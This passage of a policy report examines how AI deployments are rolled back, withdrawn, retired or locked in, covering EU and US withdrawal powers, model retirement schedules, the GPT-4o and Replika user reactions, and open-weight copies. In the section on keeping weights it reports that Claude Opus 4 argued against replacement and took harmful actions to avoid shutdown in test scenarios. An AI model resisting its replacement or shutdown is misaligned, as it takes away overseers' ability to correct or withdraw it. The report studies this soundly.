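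xAI was slower to act on its chatbot Grok. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began getting Grok to turn photos of real people, including some children, into sexualised images. On January 9, 2026, X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying users, and on January 14 it announced that it had blocked such edits of real people for everyone. Indonesia and Malaysia had by then blocked Grok entirely. Reporters were still able to produce similar images weeks later.

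In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of November it had issued two safety recalls and did not yet have a fix for one of them. An operator can stop a risky use before it knows how to repair the fault, and a suspension limited to freeways disrupts passengers' travel much less than one that covers the whole service.

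Most reversals are too routine to attract attention. On July 17, 2026, a mistaken demand for extra payment stopped people from selecting Fable 5. Pingoru (2026) shows that Anthropic posted its first notice at 6:32 pm UTC and had applied a fix by 6:48 pm.

| Case | Detection | Decision | Execution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 3 days from the start of the rollout | Less than a day | About 24 hours |
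| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | About 2 days until officials heard | About a day | Under 5 hours |
| Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research, June 2026 | Hours | About a day at most | Unknown |
| Grok's sexualised images, 2025–26 | Unknown, but complaints were public by early January | About a week to the first limits | Incomplete weeks later |
| Waymo on freeways, November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
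| Fable 5 billing error, July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | At most 16 minutes from the first notice to the fix |

Where figures exist, restoring an earlier version or switching a model off took a day or less. The Grok restrictions took longer, partly because xAI was trying to block one kind of image while leaving the rest of the feature running, and a filter can miss images that a full shutdown would stop.

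Typical detection and decision times are probably longer than those in the table, because the sample makes the industry look better than it is. Companies tend to publish detailed accounts of rollbacks that worked, and journalists can only report withdrawals that have happened. The table also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed, whose detection times are still growing, and faults that a company knew about but chose to tolerate. For a fair estimate, operators would need to log every reversal and every decision not to reverse, with the time each part took.

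Releasing an update gradually can also limit harm, as can rolling it back quickly. If OpenAI had kept its GPT-4o update to 5% of users over that weekend, the same delay would have exposed a twentieth as many people. But a gradual release helps only if somebody is measuring the right thing, and OpenAI did try the update on a small group first and misread the result.

### Who can order a withdrawal

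Companies made most of these decisions themselves. Governments can also order companies to remove a system, and the EU has the most detailed rules for this. Its AI Act distinguishes a *withdrawal*, which stops a system from reaching new customers, from a *recall*, which takes it back from existing ones or disables it. An operator can do both with a hosted model by refusing requests, but a recall may be impossible to enforce for models that people have downloaded.

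If a national authority finds that a risky AI system breaks the EU AI Act, it must tell the operator to fix, withdraw or recall the system by a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the operator doesn't comply, the authority can ban or restrict the system. Other member states and the European Commission then have three months to object, and the Commission settles any dispute. An authority can also act against a system that follows the rules but still endangers people.

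The Commission has this power over general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission needs an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk before it can ask for measures to reduce that risk. Oddly, the act requires only that a request for withdrawal, a much more drastic step, be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission must give its reasons and, except in urgent cases, must normally allow the provider at least ten working days to respond.

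The United States has no comparable statute. The Senate draft of September 2026 would let the government block the release of models it considers unsafe, and companies could challenge a block in federal court, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). Developers would also have a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of this, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). But the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and Stan notes that they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29.

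A power to block releases might not have covered the June case, because Fable 5 was already in use when the government acted. Two House bills from July would apply to models already in use. The FRONTIER Act would allow temporary stop orders. The other bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

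Companies have also begun to write plans for correcting a deployment. After the June suspension, Anthropic started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for judging how serious a bypass is. The proposed scale has four criteria:

- how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
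- how easily other people could find or obtain it

Anthropic says it would begin preliminary countermeasures against the most severe bypasses, such as one that attackers were already using to cripple power grids or banks, as soon as it had confirmed their severity. It also says it is creating a team to watch for reports around the clock, which should speed up detection. But the plan doesn't specify when Anthropic would suspend a model, or how long it could take to respond to less severe cases.

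### Standard, deadline and review in the June case

The June order compares badly with most of these arrangements.

| Power or plan | Standard for acting | Time limits | Review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US directive of June 2026 | None published | None on the restrictions | No interagency review, and limited access to the courts |
| EU AI Act, risky AI systems | A risk, usually with a breach of the act | At most 15 working days to comply | Other member states, the Commission and courts |
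| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | "Necessary and appropriate" | Set case by case | EU courts |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Unsettled | Unsettled | Federal courts |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90 days for each final order | A hearing, then the courts |
| Anthropic's proposed plan | Four-part severity scale | An immediate start for the worst cases only | Not specified |

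Without a published standard, Anthropic couldn't know what would satisfy the government. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, although many security experts say that no developer knows how to build them. The government eventually accepted a classifier that blocked one technique over 99% of the time. The result was sensible, but the two sides reached it by bargaining, and another company with the same problem could get different terms.

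Anthropic's proposed scale would probably have rated the bypass as minor, since weaker models could do the same things. The government might have disagreed, but it would have had to say on which of the four points. That would have been an improvement even if they never agreed on a score. However, a developer scoring its own model has an incentive to understate the severity, so a regulator would need to check the score independently.

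The order also had no end date. An expiry date like the FRONTIER Act's might not have brought the models back sooner, because a provisional order could have lasted 45 days and the June restrictions lasted 18. But it would have changed the bargaining, because Anthropic would have known the date by which Lutnick had to justify a longer order. Under the open-ended order, delay did Anthropic a great deal of harm and the government little.

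Kessler told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that this kind of letter did not require one. Other departments give more scrutiny to a company that applies for an export licence than to one that suddenly learns it needs one. Kessler said CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, was responsible for assessing models. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it would be useful to know whether anyone asked CAISI for its opinion before 5:21 pm on June 12.

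Going to court would have been difficult. The export-control statute exempts these decisions from the usual rules for challenging a federal agency, although a company can still make constitutional claims. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was "on very shaky legal ground" because the legal authorities behind it were never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export controls assume something crosses a border, but a hosted model's weights stay on a server in the United States and only its answers leave the country. A lawsuit to settle that question could have taken far longer than 18 days, so negotiating was the faster way to restore access.

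Using export law also made the suspension broader than necessary. Earlier that month, the White House had asked Anthropic to revoke SK Telecom's access to Mythos, and the company did so immediately, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic can easily block a named customer, but it can't easily block everyone of a given nationality.

Defenders of broad discretion are right that standards and hearings take time. The EU's maximum of 15 working days is about three weeks, longer than the June suspension lasted, and an authority facing a dangerous model would want it off the same night. A government can have both speed and review by acting first and explaining soon afterwards, as the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would allow. A mistaken order then harms the developer for a limited time, and the public is better off than if the model kept running until officials finished a full review.

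Some members of Congress now want regulators to be able to act before a model is released. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three House and Senate proposals, as of early December 2026, that would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models. One is a revised FRONTIER Act, and none of the three would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest, requiring developers of advanced models to get approval before release. With only a blocking power, a model stays available until officials act, so a slow regulator leaves the public exposed. Schiff's bill would instead keep even a safe model off the market until it is approved, so developers would be the ones asking for a deadline.

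## Retired models and cancelled systems

Operators retire most AI models without being prompted by a scandal or a government order. They pick a date, tell their customers and switch the model off. This is the closest thing AI has to a working sunset clause, because the model stops on that date unless somebody decides to keep it. But nobody has to review how the model performed, and the operator alone can move the date. Anthropic says it retires models to ensure capacity for new ones, so it may retire a model that still works well.

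### How long models last

The table uses dates published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It covers API access, from a model's first release until its name stops working or starts pointing to a newer model. A few end dates are in the future.

| Model | Time in service | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 months | 61 days |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 25 months | 60 days |
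| GPT-5 | 16 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 21 months | 3 months |
| GPT-4o | 32 months | 3 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 months | 103 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 months | 29 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9 weeks | 14 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 weeks | None |

Anthropic now gives less notice before it retires a model. It gave about six months' notice for the two retirements it announced in the first half of 2025. In each of its six announcements since December 2025, it gave 60 to 62 days, roughly the minimum it promises. The Claude models that it released in 2025 and has since retired each lasted about 12 to 14 months.

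OpenAI usually gives longer notice, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are getting three months instead of the promised six. OpenAI's list doesn't specify whether the exception for safety or compliance applies here. OpenAI also removes models from ChatGPT well before it removes them from the API. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after its release. Developers can still use it until April 2027.

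Google's schedule is the hardest to plan around. The company released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026 at an introductory price that was supposed to last until the end of December. On October 8 it began sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, shows that requests for Gemini 4 Argon will also be sent to another model from December 15, nine weeks after Google released Argon as its most capable model.

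Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on June 17, 2025. Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed its shutdown as June 2026 at the earliest, and Google Cloud then set the date at June 17, 2026. A developer asked on Google's developer forum which stable model would replace it, since the obvious successors were still previews. Google Cloud later moved the date to "not before October 16, 2026". On September 18, Google restricted the model to people who had already used it, but said it was not deprecated and would stay "until further notice". On November 2, 45 days later, Google announced that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from December 1.

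A developer who had stopped preparing in September therefore had four weeks to start again. The extension may well have been sensible, like the EU's postponement of duties whose technical standards weren't ready. But a firm date in early 2027 would have been more useful than an open-ended promise that lasted six weeks.

Google and Anthropic handle requests to retired models differently by default. A request to a retired Claude model fails, so somebody soon notices. For several recent models, Google instead passes the request to a newer model and charges the newer model's price. Most customers will prefer software that keeps running, but a company that missed the announcement may now be giving its own customers different answers without knowing it. For a hospital that has tested and approved one model, an error message is safer.

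### What a developer has to redo

Developers usually write their prompts, the instructions that go with each request, by trial and error on one model, so the same wording may work badly on the model that replaces it. OpenAI advises them to run typical requests on both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. If the product needed approval from a regulator, a client or an internal safety team, they may have to get it approved again.

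Some of the work can't be moved to a new model. Many companies *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on their own examples. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the model they are based on, so every fine-tuned GPT-4o will stop on January 14, 2027. On January 6, OpenAI will stop its remaining self-service customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs, so a company that discovers the problem on January 14 won't be able to train a replacement through that service. OpenAI's testing tools were due to close on November 30, less than two weeks before GPT-5 shuts down, so some customers have had to replace their tests and their model at the same time.

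Providers also change settings. Developers have long used the *temperature* setting to control how much a model's answers vary, with a low value making results easier to repeat. Google deprecated it in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the October version of its API. A replacement model that accepts exactly the same requests may still behave differently. Google warns that the successor to Gemini 4 Argon can use more computation on complex tasks, which raises costs and slows responses.

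Studies that count how many products break when a model retires are hard to find, and the best-known measurement is old. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same programming problems. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version put extra formatting marks around its code. A program that ran the code automatically would have failed, even though the code itself wasn't necessarily worse. Developers also report losses of quality. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a discussion on Google's forum, one developer complained that a retiring model was the only one that could do a simple task reliably, and that a newer one got it wrong 90% of the time. That is one person's account of one task, and developers rarely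 post about smooth migrations.

Research suffers too, because a study that used a retired model can't be repeated exactly. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI will retire on January 14, to classify tens of thousands of social media posts. Other researchers could still apply Wu's written rules with a different model, but if they got different results, they couldn't easily tell whether the rules or the model caused the difference. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for continued access to a retired model, but probably few academics could afford it.

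### The two retirements of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. (The flattering update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025 was a version of it.) On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from the menu for most users. Within days, after protests under the hashtag #keep4o, the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, assured them of ample notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026).

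On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth, and that newer models now met those needs. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure includes free users, who couldn't choose the model, the share among those who could was higher. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people.

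Business and education customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until April 3, and software developers can use it until January 2027. OpenAI therefore gave the least time to the people most attached to the model. The API was not much help to them either. Wu notes that OpenAI removed the API's copy of the version used in ChatGPT four days after the retirement, leaving one from November 2024 as the newest fixed version.

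#### What the protesters wanted

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the first protest through 1,482 English-language posts on X, written by 381 accounts between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers coded every post. About 27% described an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One user called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business, and another mourned a companion called Rui who could not exist on any other model.

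Lai argues that the loss of choice turned these private complaints into a protest about rights. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. The figure was 52% among posts with words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of them. As Lai acknowledges, these are correlations between words in the same post, and a person who calls a change "forced" is already close to complaining about consent. The pattern makes it plausible that a gentler transition would have prevented the protest, but doesn't show it. Keeping an old model as an option for a few months would be a fairly cheap way to test the idea.

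Wu's study covers the second protest too. It gathered 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. About 40% of the posts with interpretable text gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and some gave two:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
| --- | --- |
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The model's style or the quality of its answers | 31% |
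| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

Only 2.3% of the interpretable posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Wu takes this as a sign that users doubted any replacement could work. A simpler explanation is that people who found a good replacement stopped posting under #keep4o. Both studies covered only people who used the campaign's hashtag, and Wu's 6,270 accounts posted almost ten times each on average. The studies describe what committed protesters wanted, but they can't show how many ordinary users minded the change or how badly it affected them.

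The protesters may also have been wrong about what they had lost. Many called the newer models cold or soulless. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the claim that newer GPT models had lost their empathy and rejected it. The paper also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. OpenAI said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. If so, some of the protest resulted from the fault OpenAI was trying to fix. An operator that always gave in to such protests would find it hardest to withdraw the models that users had become most dependent on.

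### A changed companion

A company can also keep a product running but change it so much that users feel they have lost it. Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion, and roughly half its users treat theirs as a romantic partner. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. As in the Fable 5 case, one government's order led a company to change its product worldwide. Luka removed erotic role play from the app for all users, without warning them.

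*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Before the update, positive and negative posts were about equally common. Afterwards, there were on average 141 negative posts and 60 positive ones a day. To check for a seasonal change in mood, the study compared these posts with those from the same weeks of 2022, and found that the negative share rose by about 12 percentage points more in 2023.

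That comparison is good evidence that the update caused the anger and sadness on Reddit. The evidence that it harmed users' mental health is weaker. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a fivefold increase in posts about mental health, from 0.13% to 0.65%. If those are shares of the same 12,793 posts, the number rose from about 4 to about 63. A rise that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but moderators were also posting links to suicide prevention hotlines, which may have encouraged people to discuss the subject. An increase in posts about distress also doesn't measure how many people became ill.

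De Freitas and colleagues also surveyed users. In one survey, 101 users recruited on Reddit reported feeling closer to their Replika than to a close human friend, though not as close as to a family member. In another, which Replika's chief executive helped to advertise, 120 users rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn various losses. Replika scored 64, between a pet (75) and a favourite brand (47). People who answer surveys in fan communities are probably much more attached than the average user, and imagined grief may differ from real grief.

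On March 24, Luka let only users who had joined before February 1 switch back to the earlier version. The switch was possible because Luka still had that version, but users had already been through seven weeks of distress.

### Keeping the weights

A company that deletes a model's weights can never bring the model back. In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. It gave four reasons:

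- Some models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and it took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other way to avoid shutdown.
- Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable.
- Researchers can still learn from old models.
- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

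The first reason matters for reversibility because a model that acts to prevent its own replacement is harder to withdraw. Anthropic hopes that gentler retirements will give models less reason to resist, but says better training is also part of the answer. It now interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences, without promising to act on them. It is unclear whether any of this changes how models behave, but storing the weights costs so little that even a small benefit would justify it.

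Keeping a model available is much more expensive. Anthropic says the cost and complexity rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3. After the model's retirement in January 2026, paying subscribers could still use it and developers could request access. Anthropic is not promising the same for other models.

Preserving a retired model's weights makes retirement closer to a long suspension. If a newer model had a serious fault, the company would have more old versions to fall back on. The company could also let investigators test a retired model after a harm it had caused was discovered. To run the preserved weights, though, engineers would need computers, compatible software, and the safeguards and instructions that the model used at the time. A rollback within a day, like OpenAI's in April 2025, depends on having the earlier version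 ready to run.

The promise also leaves Anthropic to decide whether to restore a model. Customers can't demand it, and the commitment would end if the company ceased to exist. Preserving a dangerous model also creates a risk that someone will steal its weights.

### Government systems that outsiders ended

*Automating Public Services* (Redden et al., 2022) identified 61 automated systems that governments in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Most were older and simpler than today's chatbots. They scored people or flagged them for attention in areas such as welfare, policing and child protection. The reasons for ending them included agencies' own doubts that the systems worked, protests by civil society groups, lawsuits and critical press coverage, and often several applied to the same system.

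Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 cases in which a public or private organisation abandoned an algorithm because of actual or possible harm. They found a common process with six phases: people discover a problem, diagnose its cause, publicise it and argue with the operator, and the operator then decides to stop and shuts the system down. The phases can repeat, for example when an operator makes a small change and critics have to start again.

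Both studies relied largely on published accounts, so they are likely to miss systems that agencies dropped quietly. That probably makes protests, lawsuits and journalism look more important than they are. A list of cancelled systems also cannot show how many equally bad ones are still running.

Several well-known cancellations from those years show how long such systems could last:

| System | Approximate time in use | How it ended |
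| --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud (SyRI) | Over 5 years | A court ruled in February 2020 that it violated the right to privacy |
| UK tool for sorting visa applications | 5 years | The government dropped it in August 2020, facing a lawsuit |
| Australia's automated welfare debts (Robodebt) | Just over 3 years | The government stopped the method in November 2019 as it conceded a court case |
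| Chicago police list of people at risk of involvement in shootings | Over 6 years | The police stopped using it in November 2019 after long-standing doubts about its value |

A 2016 RAND evaluation found that an early version of Chicago's list did not reduce killings. The police kept using a revised list for another three years. The evidence was public, but the police still had to decide to act on it, so detecting the problem was not the main obstacle.

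New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to answer businesses' questions about local rules. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that it was telling businesses to break the law, for example by saying that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. Mayor Eric Adams defended it as a pilot, and the city added warnings but left it running. In January 2026, 22 months after the report, his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down to save money.

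### Scheduled and forced endings

Companies retire commercial models on set dates, whereas public systems are usually cancelled after evidence against them accumulates. An operator with a retirement schedule withdraws a model within a year or two even if nobody complains, names a replacement and normally gives customers some warning. But the date does not depend on the model's quality. People who relied on GPT-4o lost access to it, and a harmful model would stay in use for just as long as a good one. The public systems ended because somebody had shown that they were unlawful, harmful or useless, but often only after they had affected people for years.

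Developers who dislike Google's short notice can move to another company, which gives Google some reason to give longer notice, but families that the Dutch government suspected of fraud could not choose a different welfare office. They had to rely on courts, journalists and campaigners, who needed time and money to find out how the system worked.

An end date in the original contract or authorisation could have shortened some of these cases. If New York had approved its chatbot for one year, the city would have had to decide whether to continue it in October 2024, seven months after the critical report. The result would have depended on who decided. Adams was defending the chatbot at the time, so his office probably would have renewed it if it could have done so alone, much as presidents keep renewing their own emergency declarations. A city council vote would have been a more serious test,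 because council members could have called The Markup's reporters and the affected businesses to testify, and the chatbot would have shut down unless a majority voted to keep it.

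## What makes an AI deployment hard to reverse

New York's chatbot was easy to end once a mayor wanted to, because businesses could still ask city staff their questions. Other AI systems get harder to withdraw the longer people use them. This is *lock-in*, where a choice becomes harder to reverse because of what people build, buy, learn or lobby for after they make it. Lock-in can make a sunset clause or a rollback nearly useless even when the procedure works perfectly.

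### Downloaded copies

Open weights produce the most complete lock-in, because a developer can't switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft released the weights of the language model WizardLM-2, then took them down within about a day because the team had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then other people had the files. They put copies back on Hugging Face, the site that hosted the originals, and commercial services kept offering the largest version. That version's licence let anyone redistribute it, so Microsoft had no obvious legal way to stop them. WizardLM-2 doesn't seem to have done much harm, but the copies would have spread just as fast if testing had later turned up a serious problem.

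Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026 people had downloaded them 2.04 billion times, up from 339 million a year earlier. (Lambert and Brand also give a total of over 3 billion, perhaps because the lower figure leaves out unexplained spikes in the older data.)

Neither total is a count of working copies. A program that downloads the same model for a test every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it on a thousand servers adds one. The public counts are also fairly rough, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) instead used Hugging Face's internal records, which leave out duplicates. But the exact number matters little for a dangerous model, because one surviving copy is enough to restart the spread.

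People also train open models further and publish the results under new names, so a recall would have to reach these derivatives too. Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026. Meta's Llama models still accounted for about a tenth, although Meta had released few models in the previous year.

Rollback and suspension don't work once people have copied a model. A government can still order large hosting sites to remove it, which would make it harder for casual users to find, and interest in most old models fades as better ones appear. Neither helps much against a determined person who wants a particular dangerous ability, because the old copy works as well as it did before.

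### Skills without AI

A hospital can switch off an AI tool in minutes, but patients may suffer if its doctors have become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues, which measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into bowel cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). If AI caused the whole drop, then in about one in 17 of the later procedures,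 the doctors found no adenoma where they would previously have found at least one.

The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the season or the kind of patient who had a colonoscopy without AI. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment, but the adjustment could only correct for factors the researchers had measured. The size of the drop is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skills this way.

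A Norwegian trial points the other way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

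| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp without the AI were between 24% lower and 12% higher afterward than before, not adjusting for differences between patients. The Polish study's adjusted estimate was 31% lower, just outside that range, although the two studies measured different outcomes.

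Timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss could disappear after a tool is withdrawn. That would be reassuring, because the Norwegian study is much closer to what happens when a hospital reverses a deployment.

But the Norwegian trial also has limitations. AI didn't improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies after the AI was removed, too few to say much about them. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline, but doctors gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

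All the Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. Neither trial included people who learned the job with AI from the start and never learned to do it without. A hospital staffed mostly by such people would find it much harder to let a permission expire or suspend a faulty tool, and training them to work without AI would take years.

### Leases and data centres

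Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, reports a Bloomberg count of what Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have agreed to spend in future. Leases make up $1.3 trillion, and some run for 30 years. Other orders, including equipment and energy, make up $1.9 trillion. The total is rough because some of the money is unrelated to data centres and the companies report their commitments differently.

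Leases that the companies have signed but that have not yet started show the growth more clearly. Moody's put these at $662 billion at the end of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) puts them at about $1.09 trillion by August 2026, nearly four times the lease liabilities already on the companies' balance sheets. Oracle's leases mostly run for 15 to 19 years, and it still owes the rent if its customers leave. The company has warned that the leases may not match its contracts with customers.

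These commitments change what a company wants from the law. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million a year in rent and $40 million to run, and an AI service brings in $90 million. Before signing the lease, the company would expect to lose $50 million a year and would not go ahead. After signing, it loses $50 million a year if it keeps the service going and $100 million if it stops, so it is better off continuing. If the service depends on a temporary permission, the company will fight hard for renewal.

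A rule that sharply reduced OpenAI's and Anthropic's income would also threaten the big cloud providers and their suppliers. The two companies account for over $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in future revenue that customers have promised to those providers, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*.

A three-year AI law would come up for renewal ten times during a 30-year data centre lease, though no study has yet linked such leases to the outcome of a renewal vote. A lease commits an operator to computing capacity rather than to a particular model, so it does little to stop a rollback. The operator can replace a faulty model the same night, in the same building and at the same rent. The main risk is that leases could make it harder to let broad permissions expire under a sunset clause or to repeal rules that favour data centres.

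### Use and dependence

Surveys of AI adoption measure who uses it, which doesn't establish who needs it. Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it every day. According to Census Bureau figures reported in December, about a quarter of US businesses and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms were using AI.

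An employer becomes dependent on an AI system when it gives up the alternative, for example by letting go of the staff who used to do the work, cancelling the old software, or no longer updating the manual procedure. Switching off the AI then stops the work. Heavy use alone doesn't create this dependence, since a lawyer who drafts letters with a chatbot every day could still write them without it, though more slowly.

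The surveys may overstate dependence, because many users could manage without AI. They also miss people who depend on AI without using it themselves, such as a benefits claimant whose payment depends on an automated check. A small office that runs one such system could matter more than thousands of people who use a chatbot to edit their emails.

An organisation could best measure how hard a deployment is to reverse by switching the system off for a day and recording what stops, how long the backlog takes to clear, and who gets hurt. Published results of such drills are hard to find. The suspension of Fable 5 was an unplanned test, but the model was only three days old, so it is very weak evidence of what would happen if an authority suspended every model that hospitals used for a particular task.

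Customers' dependence on a model is mainly a barrier to suspending it or letting its permissions expire. Rolling it back is much less of a problem because that usually leaves the customer with a working model, provided the older version can still do the job.

### Beliefs that return to their source

People learn from AI systems, and developers train the systems partly on what people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could leave a whole population confident in false beliefs. Suppose many users tell a chatbot that an herb cures headaches. The developer trains the next version on their conversations, and it repeats the claim. The users take this as independent confirmation, although the chatbot learned the claim partly from them.

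The model has *N* agents, one AI and *N* − 1 users, who all estimate the same unknown number. Each user keeps taking noisy measurements of it. The AI gives each user's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's opinion as much as one's own. Neither the AI nor the users correct for the same evidence passing back and forth between them.

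Each trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies the recycled confidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, that factor is about 0.25, so the recycled confidence fades and everyone reaches the right answer. With both weights at 0.2, the factor is about 4. The recycled confidence then grows exponentially, while genuine evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, and the group becomes certain of a wrong number. The threshold is a factor of 1, which 100 users reach when both weights are about 0.1.

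For an AI with hundreds of millions of users, this threshold looks alarmingly low. But Qiu and colleagues caution that people tend to trust an opinion less as the group behind it grows. The weight an AI gives to each user should also shrink, and if it shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of users, adding users doesn't make lock-in more likely. Their model also leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns without human help.

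Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 agents, all run on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Another copy of the model acted as an authority that read every agent's opinion and sent back a summary. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether a shrinking population is good for future generations. After 200 rounds, opinions on each had bunched near one extreme. This shows that the loop can produce lock-in, but the setup made that likely because the agents were copies of one model, their instructions set how far they trusted the authority, and they received no new evidence.

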